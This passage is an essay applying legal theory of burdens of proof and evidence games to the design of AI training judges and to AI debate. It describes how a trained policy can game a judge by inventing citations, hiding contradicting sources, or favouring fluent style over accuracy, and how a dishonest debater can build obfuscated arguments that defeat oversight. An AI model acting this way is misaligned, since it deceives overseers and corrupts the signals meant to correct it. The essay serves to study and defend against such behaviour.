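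Demougin and Fluet describe this as the preponderance standard combined with the common-law rules that exclude evidence of reputation. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow objects that preponderance ordinarily means the overall probability, which depends on the starting odds. They disagree mostly about the name. Demougin and Fluet find that a court using the real starting odds would generally give the wrong incentives, so they have it start at even odds.

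Their result holds even when each side can withhold unfavourable evidence, provided the court interprets the omissions correctly. But it assumes that nobody can fabricate evidence. A policy can invent a citation or learn the phrases that a judge tends to trust, and then evidence that once favoured true claims no longer does. Designers would need to measure how often each kind of evidence accompanies true and false claims throughout training.

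The incentive rule does not include the cost ratio that determined the threshold for a film date or a drug dose. Kaplow's explanation is that both kinds of mistake weaken the same incentive when the only choice is between good and bad conduct. Accepting 5% more false claims lowers J exactly as much as rejecting 5% more true ones, however harmful the false claims are. The costs matter again once the policy can abstain.

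### True claims left unsaid

Mistaken verdicts can also discourage good conduct, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. A shop may avoid offering a genuine discount for fear that a court will mistake it for predatory pricing, and doctors may turn away high-risk patients because they expect mistaken malpractice verdicts. In training, a policy may similarly leave out a true and useful claim because the judge might reject it.

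Raising the standard of proof usually has opposite effects in these court cases and in training, which makes the two easy to confuse. Courts in these cases require evidence that a defendant did wrong, so a low standard produces more liability and more chilling. Training judges usually require evidence that a claim is right, so a high standard produces more rejections and more omitted truths.

In the table above, a court that imposes liability on c, d, e or f has nearly the same J as one that requires e or f (24.4 points against 26), but it makes 71% of careful people pay instead of 20%. The two courts would work about equally well if doctors could only choose between high and low care. If doctors could also give up medicine, the first court would probably drive out many more good ones, an effect that J doesn't measure.

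Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares what society gains and loses from a slightly tougher rule. Suppose the rule raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. It then deters people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains nearly 200 for each person deterred. Suppose the rule also raises the expected penalty for a similar-looking harmless act from 10 to 12. Society then loses about 11 for each harmless act deterred, which is the benefit the person would have had. The tougher rule is therefore worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful one. If the expected penalty for the harmless act had started at 60, society would lose about 61 for each one deterred, and the limit would be about three.

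Seven quantities therefore determine Kaplow's best standard. Two are the increases in expected penalties for harmful and for harmless acts, and two are the numbers of people those increases would deter from each kind of act. The other three are the harm from a harmful act and the private benefit of each kind of act. None of them is the probability that the defendant committed the act. Kaplow concludes that familiar standards such as preponderance are optimal only by chance.

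Setting a training judge's threshold for its effect on behaviour means estimating how many false claims a stricter standard would remove and how many true ones would go with them. A stricter standard does little to deter a false claim that the policy makes with 97% confidence, because the policy's expected reward for making it stays high, but it can easily suppress a true claim made with 60% confidence. A strict standard makes the most sense where the policy tends to guess and its guesses can hurt people, as with drug doses it has only partly learned, and less sense for an unusual but useful suggestion that a reader can easily check.

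J can be combined with the assertion threshold to show when the policy will keep quiet. Let F be the share of false claims that the judge accepts, and q the policy's confidence that its claim is true. The chance of acceptance is then F + q × J. If acceptance earns 1 point, rejection loses k points and abstaining scores 0, asserting pays when

q > [k/(1 + k) − F] / J.

With a perfect judge, F is 0 and J is 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Imperfect judges can produce very different thresholds even when they have the same J. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of true claims and 45% of false ones, while a strict judge accepts 55% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Both have a J of 0.5. A 1-point penalty would set a threshold of 50% under a perfect judge. Under the lenient judge, asserting a claim raises expected reward whenever confidence is above 10%, while under the strict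 judge confidence must be above 90%.

To get a 75% assertion threshold, the designers would need a penalty of about 4.7 points with the lenient judge but only about 0.74 with the strict one. With the strict judge and the textbook penalty of 3, a policy would do better to leave out even a claim to which it assigned 100% probability. The designers therefore have to base the penalty on the judge's actual error rates as well as on how bad they consider each mistake.

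Kaplow also finds that demanding stronger evidence of wrongdoing while raising the penalty can reduce chilling without losing deterrence. In Demougin and Fluet's example, a court that required f instead of accepting either e or f could multiply damages by about 3.5 and leave careless people facing the same expected payment, while the expected payment for careful people would fall from 20% of L to less than 4%. Similarly, a training judge could penalise only claims that the evidence strongly contradicts, but penalise them heavily. However, rare, large penalties probably make the training signal noisier, and an algorithm that divides scores by the group's spread would undo part of the increase in the penalty.

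Chilling is also hard to see in the judge's own record. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, shows that requiring stronger evidence of wrongdoing can increase the number of innocent people who are penalised, because more people then engage in the harmless activity and risk being penalised by mistake. Suppose a strict judge rejects 40% of true claims, so the policy makes only 100 true claims. With a more lenient judge that rejects 10%, the policy makes 800. Wrongful rejections double from 40 to 80, so designers who counted only those would think the lenient judge was worse, even though the policy now tells users far more that is true.

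### Evidence that would be the same either way

A judge that starts every claim at even odds ignores evidence that can be very informative. Demougin and Fluet apply this approach to a concert where 600 of the 1,000 people in the audience got in without paying and all the ticket stubs have been lost. An audience member picked at random is 60% likely to be a gatecrasher, but under their rules the court should disregard that figure.

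Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) defend a similar conclusion in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They compare the company's market share in the Blue Bus case, which they put at 70%, with a witness who identifies the bus as the company's and is right about 70% of the time. The probability is the same, but courts readily rely on the witness.

They argue that the difference is sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court probably wouldn't have made it had it been false. If a red bus had caused the injury, the witness probably wouldn't have called it blue, but the market share would have been the same. Similarly, outside the law, someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket doesn't know it has lost until they read the result in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint means the loss is no more probable than before.

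Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They would rather their children live under a legal system that is less likely to convict an innocent person than one whose verdicts better qualify as knowledge. They distrust market-share evidence for a practical reason, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose John is outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd has not paid. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. If nearly everyone has paid, the figure will help to clear him even if he hasn't. His own choice makes almost no difference to whether he is convicted, which corresponds to a difference of zero in Demougin and Fluet's formula.

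A judge that gives credit for fluent style has the same defect. Well-written claims may be true more often than clumsy ones across everything people write, so fluency can be evidence of truth. But a policy can usually state a wrong dose as fluently as the right one. If the judge would have accepted the same sentence with a different number, the policy gains nothing by getting the number right.

The policy's good record is the same for all eight attempts at a question, so a yes-or-no judge that relies on it can accept them all. A judge that awards its probability as the score does a little better. In the textbook example, it gives 0.94 to a claim that matches the textbook and 0.82 to one that doesn't, a gap of 0.12. If it started from even odds instead of the policy's record, it would give 0.64 and 0.33, a gap of 0.31.

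Fluency varies between attempts, so it doesn't cancel out in this way. The update strengthens the best-written attempt whether or not it is true, and over time the policy becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Designers can check for this by taking true claims, changing only the fact in each to make it false, and measuring how far the judge's acceptance rate falls. That fall is the judge's J on those claims, with style and record held constant.

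A record is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a finished answer. That person wants the most accurate probability available, and the decision doesn't affect what the policy learns unless it becomes training data.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Excluding informative evidence leads to more mistaken verdicts. Enoch and colleagues accept this and argue that better conduct outside court can make up for it. The trade is more clearly worthwhile in training, because a wrong verdict on a practice answer hurts nobody directly and what matters is how the policy behaves afterwards. The exception is a wrong verdict that teaches the policy to withhold a true claim.

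Enoch and colleagues also concede that a record can encourage good behaviour. If courts used past gatecrashing as evidence, John would have a reason not to start. This matters less for a policy trained on groups of attempts. One more true claim barely changes the policy's overall record, and any benefit from that change goes to later attempts, whether their claims are true or false. The update after the claim compares it only with the other attempts at the same question.

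In the sharpest criticism, *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) agree that incentives matter but argue that Enoch and colleagues get them wrong in important ways. They examine the Blue Bus case in detail, and it differs from John's. If the Blue Bus Company had to pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, it would still save money by preventing its own accidents. Its smaller rival would never pay for these accidents, so it would lack that reason to be careful. Enoch and colleagues had already called it an open question how incentives affect companies' decisions about precautions and drivers' hours.

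Suppose a judge relies on the policy's track record and rejects every claim about drug interactions because the policy is usually wrong about them. This would train the policy to make fewer such claims, which may be an improvement. But it can't teach the policy which claims to keep, because the verdicts don't depend on whether each claim is true.

Hawthorne and colleagues find a much better incentive-based case for statistical evidence in toxic torts, which are lawsuits over harm from substances such as industrial chemicals. Sridharan (2025) adds that courts do base liability on statistics in these cases, and proposes that direct, but not indirect, statistical evidence can justify this. Such figures may encourage care partly because they can depend on what the company did, whereas the number of buses a company owns doesn't depend on how carefully its drivers drove that day. If a factory's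 waste doubles the local rate of a disease, the rate would not have risen had the factory contained the waste.

Another critic, the evidence scholar Michael Pardo, argues that sensitivity does not explain the law and should not guide it, partly because courts accept some statistics and reject others. Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, reply that the only numbers they object to are base rates, such as market share. DNA evidence comes with a probability of error, but investigators would probably not have found a person's DNA at the scene if that person had not been there. By the same reasoning, a judge can properly use a source check that is wrong 5% of the time, as long as the check usually gives a different result when the claim is false. Enoch and Spectre add that their argument about incentives would hold even if philosophers settled on a different account of what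 is wrong with statistical evidence.

In *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, Enoch and Fisher don't claim that the argument covers every case. They suggest that whether courts admit statistical evidence should depend on the type of misconduct. They distinguish crimes that will happen whatever one person decides, like gatecrashing at a crowded stadium, from crimes that nobody will commit if the suspect stays at home.

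Ronald Allen, the relative plausibility theorist, complains that the whole debate relies on "weird hypotheticals". In a real gatecrashing case, somebody would have kept a receipt, and lawyers would look for more evidence than a head count. Enoch (2021), in *How to Theorize about Statistical Evidence (and Really, about Everything Else)*, replies that simplified cases help to isolate what matters, and that Allen still needs to say whether the two kinds of evidence differ when everything else is equal. Allen's complaint applies less to a training judge, because a language model given only a question and an answer, with no way to search, may have little to go on except how the answer reads and how often such answers are right.

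## What silence should count for when evidence is missing

An AI judge that finds no evidence for or against a claim still has to score it. That score, the default verdict, can be anything from full marks to a penalty. Courts usually rule against the party making the claim when the evidence leaves them in doubt, and even Scotland's "not proven" verdict set the accused free. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, observed that scholars had not convincingly explained why a court's uncertainty should hurt one side more than the other. One answer is that a party's silence can itself be evidence, depending on what that party probably knew and what it stood to gain by speaking.

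### When silence is bad news

Suppose a seller holds a certificate that rates an item's quality at 30, 60 or 90, with each rating equally likely. Buyers know the seller has the certificate, but they see it only if the seller shows it. If buyers paid the average of 60 for an item whose certificate wasn't shown, every seller with a 90 would show theirs. The hidden certificates would then be 30s and 60s, so buyers would pay only 45, and sellers with a 60 would show theirs too. Only the 30s would stay hidden, so buyers should treat silence as the worst rating.

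Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Hart, Kremer and Perry point out in *Evidence Games* (2016) that the argument depends on everyone knowing that the speaker is fully informed.

Similar reasoning can apply to a policy with a search tool. If a drug database has an entry for every licensed medicine and the policy can freely open it, an answer that gives a dose without quoting the entry is suspicious, but only once the policy has learned that quoting a supporting entry raises its score. Early in training, it may leave out entries whether or not they support its answer, and a judge that treated every omission as concealment would reject many correct doses.

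### When the speaker may have nothing to show

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling fails if the speaker may have no evidence. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a professor negotiating a salary. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Evidence might be a journal's decision on a recent paper. The professor can show or hide the decision but cannot forge it.

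| Professor's evidence | Share of professors | Value | What the dean sees | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25% | 90 | The good evidence | 90 |
| None | 50% | 60 | Nothing | 50 |
| Bad | 25% | 30 | Nothing | 50 |

A professor with bad evidence hides it and looks exactly like one who has none. The dean therefore pays silent professors their average value:

(0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / (0.50 + 0.25) = 50.

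Professors who truly have no evidence get 10 less than they are worth, and those hiding bad news get 20 more.

Paying 50 is unfair to the first group, but any other payment for silence would give the dean a higher average loss, if loss is the square of the gap between salary and value. Paying 50 gives an average loss of 150. Paying 60, on the assumption that no silent professor is hiding bad news, gives 225. Paying 30, on the assumption that they all are, gives 450, because two thirds of them really have no evidence.

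How much to discount silence depends on how often speakers have evidence. If 90% of professors had evidence, half of it good and half bad, silence would be worth about 35, compared with about 58 if only 10% had any.

The salaries can also stand for probabilities. Suppose a policy's claims are 90% likely to be true when it has found support, 60% when it has found nothing and 30% when it has found a contradiction. Once the policy learns to hide contradictions, only half of its unsupported claims are true, so a judge with a 55% acceptance threshold should reject them. If designers had tested the policy earlier, while it still reported contradictions, they would have found that 60% of its unsupported claims were true and told the judge to accept them.

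### Announcing the rule in advance

The dean does no better by announcing a salary scale before hearing from anyone. To get a professor to show bad evidence, the scale must pay at least as much for bad news as for silence. But professors with bad news are worth 30 and those with no evidence are worth 60, so paying the first group more than the second makes the errors larger. The best scale pays both groups 50, which is what the dean would have paid without an announcement.

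Hart and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of situations they call evidence games, the best scale the dean could announce and stick to gives each speaker the same reward the dean would choose after seeing the evidence. Their proof relies on four conditions.

- Every speaker wants the highest possible reward, whatever evidence they hold.
- For any belief the judge might have about the speaker, one reward is best, and the judge likes other rewards less the further they are from it.
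- A speaker can show all their evidence or pass for someone who has less, but cannot invent any.
- A speaker tells the whole truth if it pays as well as part of the truth, and there is a tiny chance that they tell it in any case.

Commitment can help when a condition fails. In one of the paper's counterexamples, professors have either no evidence or bad evidence, and those with bad evidence want a salary near 50 because a higher one brings duties they dislike. The dean can promise 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence. Professors with bad evidence then reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The promise has to be binding because, once a professor has stayed silent, the dean would prefer to pay 60.

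The first condition roughly holds for a trained policy, and the second holds if the designers want each score to be close to the probability that the claim is true. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) reaches a similar result for a judge that can only accept or reject. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes need not be random, and the judge would still want to follow it after seeing the evidence.

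The third condition is the weakest in training, because a policy can invent a citation. If professors could all forge good evidence, they would, and the dean could only pay everyone the overall average of 60. A judge can avoid this only by opening each source and ignoring whatever it cannot confirm.

A policy also can't always show all its evidence, because answers have length limits and it learned many facts from text it can no longer identify. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a speaker with five facts, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, who can show only two. The listener wants to agree if at least three are favourable. A listener who accepts any two favourable facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, because a speaker with exactly two can always show them. If the listener numbers the facts in advance and accepts only two favourable facts with consecutive numbers,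 such as the second and third, the number of wrong cases falls to 5. A training judge could similarly specify which source the policy must show, instead of letting the policy choose.

The fourth condition doesn't hold automatically either. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, they give no training signal, so training doesn't favour full disclosure. Designers who keep a record of what the policy found could add a very small bonus for disclosing all of it, much as Hart and colleagues do in their mathematics.

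People don't behave quite as this theory predicts. When Osun and Ozbay tested it in their own *Evidence Games*, committing to rewards in advance did change the outcome. Their explanation is that some people dislike lying enough to show bad evidence even when it costs them money, and someone who commits can use this to judge them more accurately. A language model might start reinforcement learning with a similar habit. But while an experiment barely changes a person's dislike of lying, each update that scores disclosure below silence makes the model less likely to disclose next time.

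Speakers in the salary example also never have to look for evidence. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2023) studies speakers who search without knowing what they will find, which is closer to how a policy with a search tool works. The judge again gains nothing from commitment if it can only accept or reject. With a wider range of rewards, this result requires stronger assumptions about the judge's preferences.

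### Who should have to produce the evidence

The default affects whether anyone looks for evidence. Suppose a professor with no evidence could take a test that gives a result of 90 or 30 with equal probability, and could hide a bad result. If the salary for silence is 60, the test raises the professor's expected salary from 60 to 75. If it is 50, the test raises the expected salary from 50 to 70, and if it is 30, from 30 to 60. A test that costs the professor 18 is worth taking when the salary for silence is 50 or 30, but not when it is 60.

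With two parties, silence can count against either one. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who relies on what a plaintiff and a defendant choose to submit, without knowing how much either knows. The unravelling argument does not apply here, but the arbitrator can sometimes follow a simple rule that takes into account how well informed each side is likely to be.

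When neither side produces a piece of evidence, silence counts more heavily against the side that was more likely to have it. Suppose one document would settle a dispute and is equally likely to favour either side. The defendant has a copy 80% of the time and the plaintiff 60% of the time, and each produces it only if it helps them. If the document favours the plaintiff, it stays hidden 40% of the time, but if it favours the defendant, it stays hidden only 20% of the time. So when nobody produces it, the plaintiff is twice as likely as the defendant to be in the right.

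Demougin and Fluet find the same tendency in their model of careful and careless doctors. They also find that a burden of proof can create the pattern of silence that justifies it.

In an example with six possible bodies of evidence, a patient can show only that the full evidence is either b or e. Evidence b strongly suggests high care, and e suggests low care. One of these two occurs 41.2% of the time with careful doctors and 37.2% of the time with careless ones, so the patient's partial evidence slightly favours the doctor. The doctor can produce the rest of the file 80% of the time, at some expense.

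Suppose the court will make the doctor pay unless the rest of the file appears. Doctors with b will then produce it whenever they can, so those who stay silent either have e or have b and can't prove it. Under this rule, 33.8% of careless doctors and 23.4% of careful ones stay silent. Silence now suggests carelessness, so the court is right to hold it against the doctor.

Now suppose the court will excuse the doctor on the partial evidence. No doctor then has a reason to pay to produce the file, so the court learns nothing from silence. The figures stay at 41.2% and 37.2%, and the court is right to excuse the doctor.

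Each rule is therefore correct given the behaviour it causes, but putting the burden on the doctor encourages care more. Under that rule, low care raises the doctor's probability of having to pay on this evidence by 10.4 percentage points. When the burden is on the patient, who can prove e 60% of the time, low care raises that probability by 8.4 points.

A court can't find the better rule just by checking that its verdicts fit the evidence it receives. Demougin and Fluet suggest that legislators or higher courts could assign the burden of proof. Alternatively, the trial judge could announce during the hearing how the case will end unless someone produces more evidence. German civil judges give such warnings. In the model, a judge who starts from even odds and has to stand by these announcements always reaches the better outcome.

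Designers of a training judge can make the same mistake. If the judge accepts unsourced claims, the policy gains little by looking for sources, and its unsourced claims may be about as accurate as the rest. Designers who measured this would conclude that the lenient default does no harm. Under a stricter default, the policy would attach sources where it could, and the claims still unsourced would mostly be doubtful. Designers can observe this only by training under the stricter default. A judge could also follow the German practice by returning each answer once, noting which claims it will reject unless the policy supports them.

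Hay, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, questions the usual practice of making the party who brings a claim prove it. Plaintiffs who expect a trial to expose a bad case have no incentive to bring one. If this means most claims are good, it may be cheaper to make defendants disprove the few bad ones than to make plaintiffs prove all the good ones. In training, this would mean accepting each claim unless the judge finds evidence against it. That could save a lot of checking when the judge is good at finding contradictions. Otherwise, nothing discourages the policy from making bad claims, and Hay's argument no longer applies.

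### How courts treat missing evidence

Courts draw different conclusions from missing evidence depending on why it is missing. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. This applies unravelling to damages, because the goldsmith clearly had the stones and would have shown them if they had been poor.

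A party that no longer has the evidence may have lost it by accident. Under Rule 37(e) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them and was not merely careless.

In an American criminal trial, the right to silence bars the jury from treating a defendant's refusal to provide information as a sign of guilt, known as drawing an adverse inference. England has allowed this inference in some circumstances since the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act of 1994. Suspects there risk damaging their case if they keep quiet about a fact under questioning and then rely on it at trial.

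Hart and colleagues think their theorem supports allowing adverse inferences, because the best rule a court could commit to would interpret silence just as a well-informed judge would. But they assume that nobody can invent evidence, when in fact guilty suspects can invent stories. If silence counted against them, more of them might lie, which would make innocent suspects' true accounts harder to believe.

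A penalty for silence could likewise teach a policy to invent citations, unless the judge opens them. Unlike courts, designers can record every page the policy reads. Suppose the record shows that the policy read simvastatin's prescribing information and then left out the passage that contradicts its advice about a twelve-hour gap. The judge can treat that omission as severely as the jury treated the goldsmith's. If the policy searched for the timing of muscle pain and found nothing, the lack of a source is much weaker evidence against the claim. If the policy never searched, the missing source doesn't suggest concealment, but a lower score would encourage the policy to search next time.

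### Flaws that nobody can find

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer and another criticises it in front of a judge. In the version relevant here, the defender divides its answer into smaller claims, the critic chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a computer program. The dispute narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a software library is in use.

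In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a problem they could not fix (*Debate update*). A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Only a few of its many steps are wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the mistake.

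Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast mathematical test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to argue that it has no prime factors. The debater chooses a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the opponent picks one, the dishonest debater can divide that range in the same way. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, so it wouldn't defeat debate, but they believe that similar arguments that are harder to recognise are possible for every physics question they studied.

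To build an obfuscated argument, the debater repeatedly chooses a relevant subclaim that sounds honest, would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would still have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After many such steps, a debater defending a wrong answer has probably included several false assumptions without knowing which they are.

Neither accepting nor rejecting by default lets the judge separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones. If the judge accepts an argument whenever the critic fails to locate a flaw, both kinds win. Both lose if the judge rejects an argument whenever the critic insists there is a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest critic can then defeat any long honest argument. Youden's J is zero in both cases, so the debaters gain nothing by being honest.

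Random checks barely improve on this. If one of a debate's thousand steps is wrong, checking a single random step exposes the flaw once in a thousand debates, which gives a J of 0.001. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding it.

Requiring very strong proof for each step doesn't help much either. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of each of two honest arguments and found around thirty claims in each. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even if each claim had a 99% chance of being true, thirty independent claims would all be true only 74% of the time.

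If the judge knew that the critic would find any flaw that existed, the critic's failure to find one would be good evidence for the argument, just as a seller's failure to show a certificate is good evidence of a low rating. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way to test whether the debaters can solve the kind of problem they are arguing about. When the defender divides a problem into parts, the critic may give the defender a related problem whose solution the critic already knows. In the factoring case, the critic could multiply two large primes and ask the defender to find them. If the defender can't, its failure to find factors in some range is no evidence that there are none. The test works for some kinds of problem but not others.

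Another option is to increase the burden of production. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier protocol in which the defender writes out the whole argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. An honest debater can then win without unreasonable effort. But a model defending its own code might have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

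### Making the prover locate the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose dividing the burden differently. In prover-estimator debate, the critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that it is correct.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
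3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains the difference if it predicted the direction correctly and loses it if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of new estimates.

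The prover receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator assigns a high probability to the prover's answer. After that, the prover can gain only by identifying an error in the estimator's probabilities. If neither model can find an error, the estimator wins.

Suppose the prover divides a false answer into five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and still be certain that the answer is false, because it expects exactly one of the five to be false. The prover might choose one and say that 80% is too low. If the truth about that subclaim comes out in the next round, the prover gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 one time in five, so on average it gains nothing from obfuscation, even though nobody has found the flaw.

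An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of error is never more than ρ times the highest probability of error among its subclaims. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of twenty essential steps has a ρ of 20, because twenty separate 1% risks can add up to 20%.

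The paper's main theorem has two parts. First, suppose an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument. It then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. Second, for any prover there is an estimator, not much more computationally demanding, that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

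where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that often answers wrongly therefore earns less than an honest one could. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem that came from the way an earlier preprint defined stability.

The second part of the theorem doesn't require stability. The default is safe, but the protocol rejects a true answer if the only available argument for it is unstable. This is an obvious problem for long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and use debate for claims that rest on less precise evidence.

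Stability also affects how many debates training needs before the policy gets a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, it is about 64 for a ρ of 4 and about 8,000 for a ρ of 20.

The guarantee against dishonest provers is weaker in practice than it may sound. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The theorem assumes that the estimator responds almost perfectly to the prover's current strategy, so the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for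 each prover update.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. That seems fair, because the original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol still rejects many of the honest ones. How many it rejects depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, which is still an open question. A claim that a drug works may have a stable argument if many independent trials support it, but a dosing schedule in which every line relies on the one before probably does not.

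## Whether human and machine judges apply the standard they are given

A standard of proof has an effect only if the judge applies it. A juror told to convict only if guilt is proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" may convict when 70% sure, and a language model told to accept only well-supported claims may accept weak ones. Researchers have been measuring this gap between the stated and applied standards for more than fifty years in people, but for only a few years in AI judges.

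### What the words mean to judges and jurors

For *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked the judges of his federal court in New York what percentage they attached to each standard of proof. Nearly all put preponderance of the evidence at just over 50%. Their figures ranged from 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so one judge's figure for the criminal standard was almost the same as another's for clear and convincing evidence. C.M.A. McCauliff's larger survey of federal judges, published in 1982, found averages of roughly 55%, 75% and 90% for the three standards, close to the figures scholars usually assume.

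Jurors separate the standards less clearly. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan (1971) asked jurors and students, as well as judges, to express the standards as probabilities. The jurors placed preponderance at around three quarters, not far below their figure for reasonable doubt. A jury that applied that figure would reject civil claims that were 65% likely to be true. Judges in England now usually tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt. In a survey by Michael Zander in 2000, many members of the public took that to mean 100% sure, a standard nobody could meet.

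Stated percentages are weak evidence of how people decide, because survey respondents don't have to reach a verdict, as mock jurors do. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) gave mock jurors the same civil case under one of three standards. Some jurors read the standard as an ordinary legal definition, and others read it as a percentage (51%, 71% or 91%). Fewer jurors found for the plaintiff as the percentage rose, but changing the legal definition made no reliable difference.

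The wording of an instruction can still shift a jury's threshold, although the traditional wordings don't do so dependably. In a 1976 experiment by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, mock jurors who heard a demanding definition of reasonable doubt convicted less often than those who heard a lax one. Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick (1996) compared several definitions used in American courts and found that jurors told to be "firmly convinced" of guilt set the highest standard and followed the strength of the evidence most closely.

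### Why Nevada rejected a numerical scale

If percentages work better than words, we might expect courts to use them. The trial judge in *McCullough v. State* (Nevada, 1983) described the standards to prospective jurors on a scale from zero to ten, with the civil standard at just over five and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half.

The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and thought any attempt to quantify it could lower the prosecution's burden and would probably confuse jurors. Nevada law also sets the only definition of reasonable doubt that a judge may give.

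The worry about lowering the burden was well founded in this case. Most judges put clear and convincing evidence at seven and a half out of ten, and by the formula for weighing the two errors, that number implies that convicting an innocent person is only three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. But this is an objection to the number she chose, and a judge who said nine and a half would have avoided it. Kagehiro and Stanton's results are evidence against the worry about confusion. A better reason for courts to hesitate is probably that a number makes public how many wrongful convictions the law allows.

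Designers of a training judge have no such reason to avoid numbers, and their judge can compare two numbers correctly. Their problem is that the judge's probabilities may be inaccurate.

### A third verdict

Until recently, Scottish juries could return a verdict of guilty, not guilty or not proven, and the last two had the same legal effect. "Not proven" looks like a natural label for evidence that falls short, so its effect on jurors matters to anyone who wants to give an AI judge an "insufficient evidence" option.

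The largest experiment is *Scottish Jury Research* (2019), by Rachel Ormston and colleagues. They showed a filmed rape or assault trial to 969 people, who deliberated in 64 mock juries. Some juries could choose guilty, not guilty or not proven, and others only guilty or not guilty. Jurors were less likely to favour conviction when not proven was available, even though the evidence and the standard for a guilty verdict were the same. They also disagreed about what not proven meant. Some used it as a compromise, some used it to say that they thought the accused was guilty but the prosecution hadn't proved it, and some wrongly believed that it allowed a retrial.

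The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in September 2025, and juries in trials that began on or after 1 January 2026 choose only between guilty and not guilty. Because this change might have led to more convictions, the same act raised the majority needed for a guilty verdict from 8 of the 15 jurors to 10.

Giving an AI judge an extra label could similarly reduce the number of claims it accepts as well as the number it rejects. Designers who add one should therefore measure the judge's error rates again. They should also define the label by what the judge found, so that the judge doesn't use it as a compromise between accepting and rejecting.

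### Following a rule and weighing evidence

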